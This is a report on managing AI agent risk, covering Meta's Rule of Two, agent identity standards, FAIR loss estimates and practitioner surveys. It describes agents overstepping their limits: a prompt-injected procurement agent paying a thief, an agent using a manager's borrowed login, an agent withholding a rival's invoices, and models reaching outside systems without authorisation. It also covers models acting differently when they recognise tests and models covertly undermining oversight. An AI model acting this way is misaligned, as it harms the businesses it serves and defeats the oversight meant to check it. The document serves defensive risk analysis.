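Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a very short list of this kind. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

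An agent that needs all three within a single context should work only under supervision, such as human approval, because the most damaging prompt injections need a way in, something valuable to reach and a way to act. Removing any one of these stops the attack.

The procurement agent has all three, because it reads strangers' email, searches confidential contracts and makes payments. The manufacturer could remove any one of them, and the results would be very different for the three agents that caused trouble earlier.

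| Property removed | What the agent would do | Hijacked agent ($9,500 theft) | Overreaching agent (manager's login) | Adversarial agent (withheld invoices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pay only from documents that staff have checked | Stopped, unless staff let a bad document through | Still possible | Still possible |
| B | Sort and answer email, with no access to contracts, payments or logins | No theft, but misleading replies possible | Stopped, if the isolation holds | Still possible, by not passing invoices on |
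| C | Prepare payments and replies for a clerk to release | Stopped, if the clerk notices | Stopped, if the manager's login is also out of reach | Still possible, because the clerk sees only what the agent proposes |

The manufacturer could also split the work into two sessions. The first would read the email and fill in a form with the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount. The second would pay the invoice from the form without seeing the email. This works only if the form has no free-text fields and the sessions do not share memory, since free text or shared memory could carry the outsider's words into the second session.

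In *New prompt injection papers*, the software developer Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything sensitive, as with the misleading replies in the table. Willison also noted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

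The rule limits an overreaching agent only if the company happens to satisfy it by giving up B or C. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that changes production systems with few human interventions. It satisfies the rule because filters keep untrusted data away from it, but those filters would not stop it from using someone else's login to finish a task. The assistant that removed a gym customer from a waiting list did so without an injected instruction. Meta acknowledges that the rule is not sufficient against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and does not replace least privilege.

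### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example security systems from commercial products. In February 2026, it proposed a project to adapt existing standards to agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The candidates include OAuth, which lets a program receive limited access without the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities.

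They ask the public several open questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict, and how to handle authority that a person delegates to an agent. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined answer. A reviewer who has confirmed access to each source separately will not have considered the sensitivity of the combined data or whether the user may see it.

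The project would begin with agents inside a company and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The manufacturer could use the results for its own procurement agent but not for a supplier's agent that writes to it. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST summarizes the comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and accepts more on a rolling basis. The final product is supposed to be a practice guide, but the centre is still working out the project's scope.

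In a second project, NIST is developing overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system, so that companies do not have to work out which controls apply. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. When NIST renamed the project in October 2026, the only outline on its page was for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) had issued in January as a discussion draft. A company that wants an official list of controls for its agents will therefore have to wait or adapt the general catalogue itself.

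### One product in use

Commercial products have moved faster. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, now generally available, gives agents their own accounts in the system many companies already use for staff. It separates the role of human owner, who handles the technical setup, from that of human sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and access reviews. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity. If the sponsor leaves the company, the sponsor's manager takes over the responsibility.

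An agent can receive permissions in a package with an end date. According to Microsoft, the sponsor gets a warning as the date approaches and may request an extension, which can require fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. This improves on a review in which a busy manager clicks "confirm" for every row, because neglect now removes access. But if the package expired while the finance manager was on leave, the procurement agent would have invoices to pay and no permitted way to pay them. The agent was in roughly this situation when it used the manager's login, so the manufacturer would need a second sponsor.

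The product also lets a company create many agents from one template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, and apply the same access controls to all of them. But in Microsoft's development platform, agents in the same project still share one identity until someone publishes them. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, also records that access policies for agents do not apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because the system treats the user as the one seeking access. An administrator who wrote a strict policy for agents but forgot the one for users would leave agents unrestricted when they act for users.

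Microsoft is also testing a policy that warns owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. This should help with abandoned agents, but it would not affect the procurement agent, which is never idle. Microsoft staff told customers in May 2026 that periodic reviews of agents were still manual and that more automation would follow (Microsoft, 2026). The documentation describes the product's features but contains no evidence that companies using it remove more unnecessary access.

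### What an agent can reach without permission

All these measures concern what an agent is permitted to do. An agent may be able to do more by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten credential, and NIST warns that this can happen even under strictly limited authorisation. At OpenAI, a review on the morning of 26 June would have found agents with ordinary access to the software repository, but by the end of the day some had administrator rights over it.

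A company can narrow the gap, mostly through work outside the agent's own row in the review. It can fix known flaws, isolate the agent's network and search for credentials without a current owner. NIST recommends managing credentials properly across the enterprise, because an agent may find one that has nothing to do with its job. The manager's login was such a credential, so even a perfect review of the procurement agent's own permissions would have missed it.

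The reviewer should therefore also see the test results recorded in the inventory, which can show that a route exists but can't rule out others.

### What tight permissions cost

Companies buy agents so that staff do not have to direct every step, and each restriction reduces that benefit. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes chief information security officers trying to contain over-privileged agents while keeping them useful.

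At the manufacturer, a clerk who spent three minutes checking each of 200 payments would need 10 hours a day. Two clerks would need a total of 16 hours to do the whole job without the agent, so checking everything would take more than half of the time the agent saves. If the clerk checked only payments above $5,000 or to a new bank account, perhaps 30 a day, the work would take an hour and a half. Those checks would still include the $6,000 quotation and the $9,500 theft, but the other 170 payments would go out unchecked.

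People also review requests less carefully when they have to approve them often. NIST compares frequent approval requests to the login prompts that attackers send repeatedly until a tired user accepts one. If an agent keeps asking for access, people get used to clicking "allow", and the company gets little oversight for the time they spend. NIST mentions one alternative, which is to approve a plan of the agent's actions in advance. This suits routine payments better than work whose steps can't be predicted.

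The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend starting with narrow access and widening it as evidence accumulates, with a way to roll it back after failures. A review can therefore add permissions as well as remove them. If the clerk's checks found no bad payments for several months, the finance manager might raise the threshold from $5,000 to $7,000, and lower it again whenever the supplier changed the model.

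## FAIR and the likelihood that an AI agent causes a loss

Knowing what the agent's bad payments are likely to cost in a year would help the manufacturer's finance manager decide which payments a clerk should check. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating such losses in money. The Open Group, an industry consortium, maintains a standard version of it, and the FAIR Institute, a professional body, publishes guides to using it.

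### How FAIR breaks down a risk

The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* splits risk into parts that an analyst can estimate separately. For average values, the calculation is:

- Risk = loss event frequency × loss magnitude
- Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility
- Threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action
- Susceptibility = the probability that threat capability exceeds resistance strength

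Contact frequency is how often a threat actor comes into contact with an asset, and probability of action is the chance that it then acts against the asset. Such an act is a *threat event* even if it does no harm. In The Open Group's example, a technician who trips over a power cord in a data centre causes a threat event, but causes a loss event only if the cord comes out. Threat capability is the skill, time and resources the actor can apply, and resistance strength is how much of that capability the controls can withstand.

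Suppose fraudsters come across the manufacturer's invoice address 100 times a year and send a false invoice 40% of the time, which makes 40 threat events. If 5% of the false invoices get past the manufacturer's checks, it suffers two losses a year. At $9,500 per loss, the risk is $19,000 a year. A real analysis would replace each number with a range, such as 20 to 80 false invoices, and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws from the ranges thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible annual losses, which matters because most losses from computer systems are small and a few are very large.

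The analyst does not have to estimate every factor. A company that already counts the false invoices it receives can start from threat event frequency without estimating contact frequency.

### When the threat actor already has access

FAIR's definition of a threat actor includes objects and substances as well as people, so an AI agent qualifies, though the terms need some reinterpretation.

| FAIR term | For a fraudster outside the company | For the procurement agent |
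|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often fraudsters find the invoice address | How often the agent has an opportunity to do a particular kind of harm |
| Probability of action | Share of fraudsters who then send a false invoice | Share of those opportunities in which it does the harm (its propensity) |
| Threat capability | Skill at forging invoices | What the model can do with the tools and logins it can reach |
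| Resistance strength | How good a forgery the checks can detect | How well controls outside the agent stop what it tries to do |

The Open Group distinguishes random, regular and intentional contact. Its example of regular contact is a cleaning crew that comes by at 5:15 every evening, when there may be cash on a desk. The procurement agent also has regular contact with the payment system, but few of its 5,000 actions a day offer a chance to do any particular harm. To estimate how often the agent will use the finance manager's login, the analyst should therefore count only the large invoices that fall due while the manager is away. Suppose there are 20 a year.

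Probability of action is harder to estimate. For intentional acts, The Open Group says it depends on the value the actor expects, the effort required, and the risk of getting caught and punished. These factors explain a thief's choices better than an AI agent's. The standard mentions artificially intelligent threat actors only briefly, with malicious programs as the example, and calls them "extensions of their human creators". The people who built the procurement agent's model did not want to delay a rival vendor's invoices, so an analyst who considered only their motives would put the probability near zero.

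FAIR does not need a motive, so the analyst can measure the probability of action instead. For a tornado that reaches a house, for example, The Open Group assumes action. In the manufacturer's staged runs, the agent used the manager's login 4 times out of 1,000, or 0.4%. With 20 opportunities a year, that rate would mean one use in about 12 years. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only four events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1%, or from one use in roughly 45 years to one in five years.

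Susceptibility also means something different for AI agents. FAIR ranks capability by percentile within a community of possible attackers, so a control at the 80th percentile withstands 80% of them. Copies of one model have much the same capability, so a control may stop nearly all of them or hardly any. An agent acting within its permissions has no control to overcome. In the case of the withheld invoices, susceptibility was therefore 100%, and the frequency of loss depended entirely on how often the agent would act.

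Analysts can also underestimate risk when an agent makes repeated attempts. Suppose a control stops 90% of attempts and the agent tries ten independent times to finish a task. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An analyst who counted the whole task as one threat event with a susceptibility of 10% would understate the risk more than sixfold. A blocked agent may also look for another route, so a new control can raise the contact frequency for a different asset. The Open Group assumes that the risk factors are independent, which is doubtful for an agent that adapts.

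The FAIR Institute's guides have begun to include AI agents. *A FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Goyal, Scott and Tucker, 2025) lists them among ten types of threat actor, as does the one-page chart in the institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025). But the taxonomy's examples, such as phishing bots and malware that adapts to avoid detection, are mostly attackers' tools, and the taxonomy includes only two kinds of intent, malicious and accidental.

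When a loss involves both a malicious party and another party, they advise treating the malicious one as the threat and the other as part of the method. This works for the hijacking, where the outsider is the threat and the agent is part of the method. The agent's use of the borrowed login was neither malicious nor accidental, so the analyst could leave the intent blank and still use the standard sentence, which names a threat, an asset, a method and an effect: "The procurement agent impacts company cash via the finance manager's login, causing an unauthorised payment."

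### The FAIR Institute's vendor-risk agent

FAIR-AIR is the FAIR Institute's procedure for applying FAIR to AI. In the institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, a company first identifies how it is exposed. Its staff may use AI tools without approval, it may build, host or rent a model, or attackers may use AI against it. The company then writes risk scenarios, quantifies them, chooses treatments and makes a decision. A typical result is a 5% chance in the next year that employees leak sensitive information through a chatbot and cost the company $5 million, an expected loss of $250,000.

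FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* adapts the procedure to agents. In its main example, an agent scans public security information about 500 vendors a day and emails the vendors to get problems fixed. The institute worries that the agent might send an important partner something that reads like a legal threat or blackmail. It assumes a fault in 0.5% of scans, reports that this produces 2.5 bad messages a week, and puts the direct cost of each at $50,000 to $250,000. It estimates the total risk at $6 million to $12 million a year.

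The figures actually give 2.5 bad messages a *day*, because 500 × 0.005 = 2.5. Correcting this changes the annual loss considerably:

| Rate | Bad messages a year | Loss at $50,000 each | Loss at $250,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 a week, as published | 130 | $6.5 million | $32.5 million |
| 2.5 a day, on 260 working days | 650 | $32.5 million | $162.5 million |
| 2.5 a day, every day | about 913 | $45.6 million | $228 million |

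The published range is too low even for the weekly rate, unless nearly every message costs close to the minimum. But a loss of $228 million a year is hard to believe for an agent that emails vendors, which suggests that the calculation lacks a term. The institute multiplies the number of bad messages by the cost of an incident, as if every bad message caused one. Many vendors would ignore a strange email or check it by phone. If a loss averages $150,000, the published range corresponds to 40 to 80 losses a year, or 4% to 9% of the 913 bad messages. That might be a reasonable estimate of susceptibility, but the institute does not give one.

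The 0.5% figure also combines model error with outside attack, since the institute describes it as a "hallucination" rate *or* one successful prompt injection in every 200 scans. Model errors should rise and fall with the number of scans, but attacks depend on whether anyone wants to make the company send such an email, so there might be none for a year and then 50 in one morning. An attacker could also pick the vendor whose anger would cost the company most.

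Errors and attacks also need different remedies. One of the institute's proposals is to send the email from a fresh session, as in the two-session split under the Rule of Two. This can help against an attack, but a false finding from the first session would still reach the second. The company therefore needs separate rows in its risk register for errors and attacks, and a third for an agent that is neither mistaken nor hijacked. The institute describes this agent as trying to maximise the number of vendors that fix their problems, and a threatening email might well achieve that.

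The institute expects that having a person approve each email, along with the filters and the fresh session, will cut the annual loss from $12 million to less than $50,000, at a cost of $80,000. But by its own figures a single incident costs at least $50,000, so the controls would have to allow fewer than one incident a year on average. If the agent still drafted 913 bad messages and the reviewer missed 5% of them, about 46 would go out, and by the institute's figures they would cost between $2.3 million and $11.4 million. To meet the institute's estimate, the filters would have to remove most of the bad drafts before review, or the reviewer would have to catch nearly all of them.

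### Checking whether the controls work

The FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM) can be used to examine such assumptions. It divides controls into three groups. Loss event controls prevent, detect or limit a loss, for example when a clerk refuses a bad payment. Variance management controls find and correct lapses, for example by testing whether false invoices get past the clerk. Decision support controls, such as regular reports on those tests, help managers make choices that fit the company's aims.

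Wan's *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM* applies the model to AI agents and treats their unpredictable decisions as variances. Wan admits that there is "no hard-and-fast rule" for deciding when an agent's decision is a variance, since someone's disagreement with it is not enough. Wan suggests measuring overall results instead, such as the absence of a major financial loss. That test would be slow for rare events, because if an agent causes a major loss once every ten years on average, about 90% of years will pass without one.

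The manufacturer can do better where it has written a rule. A payment without a matching order and delivery record is a variance whether or not it leads to a loss, and the manufacturer can count these payments every week.

### What a clean test result means

If an agent fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests show no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. If 10,000 tests show no failures, the failure rate is therefore at most about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

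At that rate, a company that gives its agents 5,000 tasks a day could still have 1.5 failures a day, or nearly 550 a year. The procurement agent handles 200 invoices a day, so it could make about 22 bad payments a year. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. To lower the limit to one failure a year at 5,000 tasks a day, the company would need about 5.5 million tests without a failure.

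Even the limit of 3 in 10,000 depends on several assumptions:

- **The tests are independent.** Suppose the company runs 100 different situations 100 times each. If the situation largely determines what the agent does, the company has in effect run only 100 tests, and the limit is about 3 in 100. At 5,000 tasks a day, that allows nearly 150 failures.
- **The tests resemble the work.** Ten thousand ordinary invoices contain no case in which the manufacturer is about to replace the agent.
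- **The checker recognises every failure.** A needless query about a rival's paperwork may look like careful work.
- **Nothing important changes.** OpenAI's 100-fold reduction in attacks came from the software and instructions around its models, so a test of the model alone may say little about a company's own setup.
- **The model behaves the same when tested.** The blackmail experiments gave reason to doubt this.

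The last assumption can fail badly. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of real cases, never does so in a case it recognises as a test, and recognises 99% of tests. Out of 10,000 tests, it would not recognise about 100, and the company should expect to see one harmful action among those. The company would have a 37% chance of seeing none. It would then conclude that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, when the real rate is more than 30 times as high. At 5,000 tasks a day, the agent would act harmfully about 50 times a day.

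Reading the model's reasoning does not settle whether it recognised the test. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic judged the model's actions to be consistent with knowing the internet was real.

### Rates taken from real incidents

Records of real incidents avoid some of these problems, but the rate depends on what the analyst counts as an opportunity. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on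 real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later discovered that it had left out some records, which contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four and no others of similar severity.

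Three incidents in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. We can infer hardly anything about the models' safety from this gap, because the wider search included many tasks unrelated to hacking. FAIR avoids this confusion by separating contact frequency from probability of action. The manufacturer needs to know how often an agent misuses a login when one is available, and a count that includes millions of harmless tasks does not measure that.

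The count of incidents may also be incomplete. In the wider search, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records that an automated scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

### One failure or a thousand

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, and each failure costs $10,000. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × $10,000 = $10,000 a year. The expected loss is the same whether the agents fail independently or all together, but the possible outcomes are very different.

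| Outcome in one year | Independent failures | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Loss that the company will not exceed in 99% of years | $40,000 | $0 |
| Chance that all 1,000 agents fail, at a cost of $10 million | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The expected loss is the same whether or not the agents are correlated. A manager who looked at the worst loss in 99% of years would think the correlated agents were *safer*, because the disaster falls just beyond the cut-off. The company therefore has to look at the extreme cases separately.

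Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. If the correlation between any two agents' failures is *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. With 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large as it would be if failures were independent. Failures could be correlated because a supplier ships a faulty update, because many agents read a document containing a planted instruction, or because agents send each other messages, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

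The Open Group's standard treatment assumes that its risk factors are independent and identically distributed. An analyst who simulated each agent separately under that assumption would miss the possibility that one update causes every agent to fail on the same day. A better model includes that failure as a single scenario with its own probability and cost. The company can also limit the damage without estimating the probability. If the payment system releases no more than $100,000 a day for all the agents together, a fault that the company stops on the first day can cost at most that amount in payments.

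### Structured estimates from experts

Companies rarely have enough incident data to estimate every term in the tree, so they have to ask people for estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a structured way to do this. The analyst writes out the steps that lead from a cause to a loss, then asks experts to estimate how likely each step is, how large the harm would be, and how uncertain they are about both. The estimates should account for how one step affects another.

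At the manufacturer, a payments clerk, an IT administrator and an outside security tester might separately estimate how often a planted instruction reaches the agent, how often the agent follows it and how often the payment goes through. For each estimate, they would give a range that they expect to contain the true answer nine times out of ten. The analyst can check their calibration with questions whose answers are known. If an expert's ranges contain the right answer only half the time, that expert is overconfident, and the analyst should widen the ranges or give them less weight.

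This is compatible with FAIR and gives it better inputs. It cannot make up for missing experience. Few people have seen an agent hold back a competitor's invoices, and experts who have read the same reports may share the same mistakes. Touzet and colleagues also warn against using a model's capability score as a measure of risk. A score for hacking ability may help estimate threat capability, but it doesn't measure how often the agent will use that ability or what the company would lose.

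A study of five industries, including nuclear power and finance, found that companies combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. A daily cap on payments is a modest example. Guarantees about the model itself are much harder to obtain, because developers train models instead of specifying their behaviour piece by piece.

### Vulnerability scores

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP starts from CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws, and adds factors that can make a flaw worse in an agent. These include how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use, according to the summary in *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. AIVSS produces a score from 0 to 10. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced the current version in March.

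OWASP intends the scores to help companies rank risks and decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or switch it off. The scores could help the manufacturer choose which of 20 weaknesses to fix first. A weakness that lets outsiders plant instructions should rank higher in an agent that pays invoices on its own than in one that only drafts replies.

A severity score does not indicate how often a loss will occur or how much it will cost, so the finance manager could not compare a score of 8 with a clerk's salary. Scoring also requires a weakness to rate, and the agent that withheld invoices had no obvious one.

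### Developers' risk reports

Customers can also consult the developer's own assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July and divides the risk of misalignment into eight claims. Anthropic considers how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would cause and whether safeguards would prevent that harm. This resembles FAIR's tree, but the ratings are mostly in words. For example, Anthropic rates unnoticed, severe misalignment that affects a model in many situations as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm it might cause.

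Verbal estimates of probability are hard to multiply. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and assume that the safeguards would fail 30% of the time, which gives a combined probability of 0.3%. Another might choose 5% and 45%, for a combined 2.25%, more than seven times as much. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The direction of the change is useful, but a customer cannot tell from the ratings whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold.

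Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without being detected. If that claim is wrong, the fact that no sabotage was observed is much weaker evidence that none occurred. Anthropic lists this as a limitation and adds that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

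METR has reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the report itself and called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review, but made no redactions. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had extensive access to non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer who accepts the overall rating may therefore still disagree about a threshold that affects what the company does next.

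METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It gives customers a source other than the company selling the model, though it still relies on the developers' cooperation.

These reports concern catastrophic harm, mainly from the use of models inside AI companies, and were not written for a company like the manufacturer. A model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe could still approve a $9,500 payment to a thief every month. The manufacturer can use the reports to learn which kinds of misconduct developers have seen and which tests they distrust, then estimate its own losses.

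### Ranges and colours

Many companies avoid these calculations by marking each risk red, amber or green. FAIR's supporters argue that this hides too much. On the NIST scale described earlier, a "moderate" likelihood covers anything from one to ten events a year. If each event loses $9,500, two kinds of fraudulent payment could have the same colour even though one costs $9,500 a year and the other $95,000.

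The Open Group considers an estimate accurate if the actual result falls within its range. One of its examples gives a 10% to 20% chance of earthquake damage costing between $1,000 and $5 million. The Open Group also warns that some modelling tools produce results more precise than their inputs can support, which gives managers false confidence. That warning applies to the claim that a few controls would reduce the vendor agent's risk from $12 million to less than $50,000.

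Yet the vendor-risk example is also good evidence for FAIR's approach. Anyone can find the confusion between days and weeks because the FAIR Institute published its inputs. If the institute had only marked the agent red, readers would have had no calculation to check and no way to notice that it had pooled errors with attacks. A range can still be badly wrong if the analyst leaves out a scenario, but a colleague can see which scenarios are included.

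A wide range can also be enough for a decision. Suppose the procurement agent passes 10,000 suitable tests. The manufacturer can then estimate between zero and 22 bad payments a year, which would cost at most $220,000 with a limit of $10,000 per payment. The clerk spends an hour and a half a day checking the riskier payments, which costs about $22,000 a year at $40 an hour. The checks would pay for themselves by stopping three thefts of $9,500 a year. Since the tests cannot rule out that many, the finance manager has good reason to keep the clerk checking.

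## What security practitioners report

The manufacturer based its loss estimate on its own tests, so other companies' experience would be a useful check. In several surveys since late 2025, security staff have reported what their AI agents have done. Most of the sponsors sell security products, and their headline figures are poor evidence of how often agents cause serious harm. The less prominent answers, about access and record-keeping, are more useful.

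### Insider incidents that involve an agent

The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers (CISOs) at companies with more than 1,000 employees. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the results in October. At 95% of the companies, the CISO linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past 12 months. This link could mean that the agent caused the incident, that a dishonest employee used it, or that it was only running on the affected system.

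Of the 600 companies, 587 reported an insider incident. On average, their CISOs attributed 72% of incidents to employees and other trusted users (43% careless or accidental acts, 29% deliberate abuse) and 28% to AI or autonomous systems.

The 95% and the 28% are compatible, because a company that records more incidents is more likely to have at least one that involves an agent. If each incident has a 28% chance of involving an agent, a company with *n* incidents has a 1 − 0.72ⁿ chance of at least one such case, which is 28% for one incident, 81% for five and 95% for nine. The 95% figure therefore depends heavily on how many incidents a large company records in a year. Pogorelec points out that it also counts any linked incident, however minor.

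Trellix found that 78% of surveyed CISOs include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Machine identities are accounts that software uses, and they existed long before AI agents, so a CISO thinking mainly of old service accounts could have said yes. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* used a stricter criterion and found that only 19% of organisations classify AI agents as equivalent to human insiders. Both figures could be right, since a company can cover agents in its insider-risk programme without treating them like staff.

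The two studies are harder to reconcile on speed. Trellix's respondents estimate that they need about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, which covers the same study as DTEX, reports that containing one took an average of 67 days in 2025. Containing an incident takes longer than responding to it, but a hundredfold difference suggests that the two groups were describing different kinds of incidents.

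### Agents that went beyond their scope

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, and published the results in August 2026. According to TechInformed, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. All respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, and 71% of the organisations had their headquarters in North America.

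In EMA's survey, 29% of organisations reported measurable impact, and another 36% reported a near miss that they caught in time. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) presents these figures as shares of the 65% that reported either outcome, but they add up to 65%, so they must be shares of the whole sample of 202. That puts the number reporting measurable impact at about 59 organisations. The impact could be data exposure, financial loss, disruption or damage to reputation, and EMA does not break it down by type or severity.

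The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, ran two surveys of IT and security professionals for different sponsors. The first, for the agent-security company Zenity, collected 445 responses in September and November 2025. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The second survey, for Token Security, collected 418 responses in January 2026, and 65% had experienced an "AI agent-related" incident (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

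Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points between samples of this size, and the two survey periods overlap by at least eight months. Different questions or kinds of respondents are a more likely explanation than a sudden rise in incidents. The Alliance analysed the data itself, but each sponsor paid for its survey and helped write the questions.

Zenity's survey also shows how results can be inflated when they are described. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% of organisations said agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% said agents never do. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone who did not answer "never".

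Token Security's headline claim that 82% of enterprises *have* unknown AI agents has a similar problem. The 82% are respondents who had *discovered* previously unknown agents in the past year, half of them (41% of the sample) more than once. The figure therefore leaves out companies that never looked, but counts any that searched thoroughly and found one forgotten agent.

### Agents that act without approval

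*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey, published in October, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent let AI decide and act in cases where a person would have had to approve a year earlier. That figure could include companies whose agents only sort support tickets. Only about three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work. In Token Security's survey, 13% reported fully autonomous agents, while 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review the riskier ones.

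The same October survey found that three in four organizations had an AI-related security issue "or warning sign" in the past year. Fewer reported specific incidents. About a quarter had an agent that connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares had one that accessed data it should not have or one that started an unapproved action.

| Survey | Headline | Stricter figure from the same survey |
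|---|---|---|
| Trellix | 95% of companies linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident | Such systems accounted for 28% of incidents on average |
| EMA | 65% saw an agent act out of scope | 29% had measurable impact |
| Zenity | "9 in 10" have routine violations | 53% have them "occasionally or sometimes" |
| Token Security | 82% have unknown agents | 41% found unknown agents more than once |
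| October permissions survey | 70% let AI act where a person used to approve | About 30% would let it change production systems unchecked |
| October permissions survey | 84% have visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action |

### What the surveys cannot separate

None of these figures separates hijacked, overreaching and merely faulty agents. Suppose EMA had surveyed the manufacturer after the four incidents in the procurement example. The respondent might not know about the borrowed login, because the payment system recorded an ordinary approval. Respondents might disagree about whether to call the hijacking and the misread quotation out of scope. Nobody would mention the withheld invoices unless someone had discovered them. The survey results could therefore overstate harm by including trivial errors and still omit the case that matters most here.

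Incidents are hard to attribute even when someone notices them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* reports that most organizations cannot clearly tell an AI agent's actions from a human's. If that is right, many of the CISOs who linked incidents to agents may have been guessing, and others may have blamed an employee for something an agent did.

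Surveys also define agents differently. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* defines them as autonomous systems that act without human intervention, then gives Microsoft Copilot as an example, although many people use Copilot as a chatbot. The Ponemon Institute's survey of 1,878 practitioners, described in ASIS International's *From Data Theft Security Control Doubts*, uses a definition that requires the AI to "learn on its own". A respondent who applied that definition strictly might exclude the procurement agent, because its model does not change as it works.

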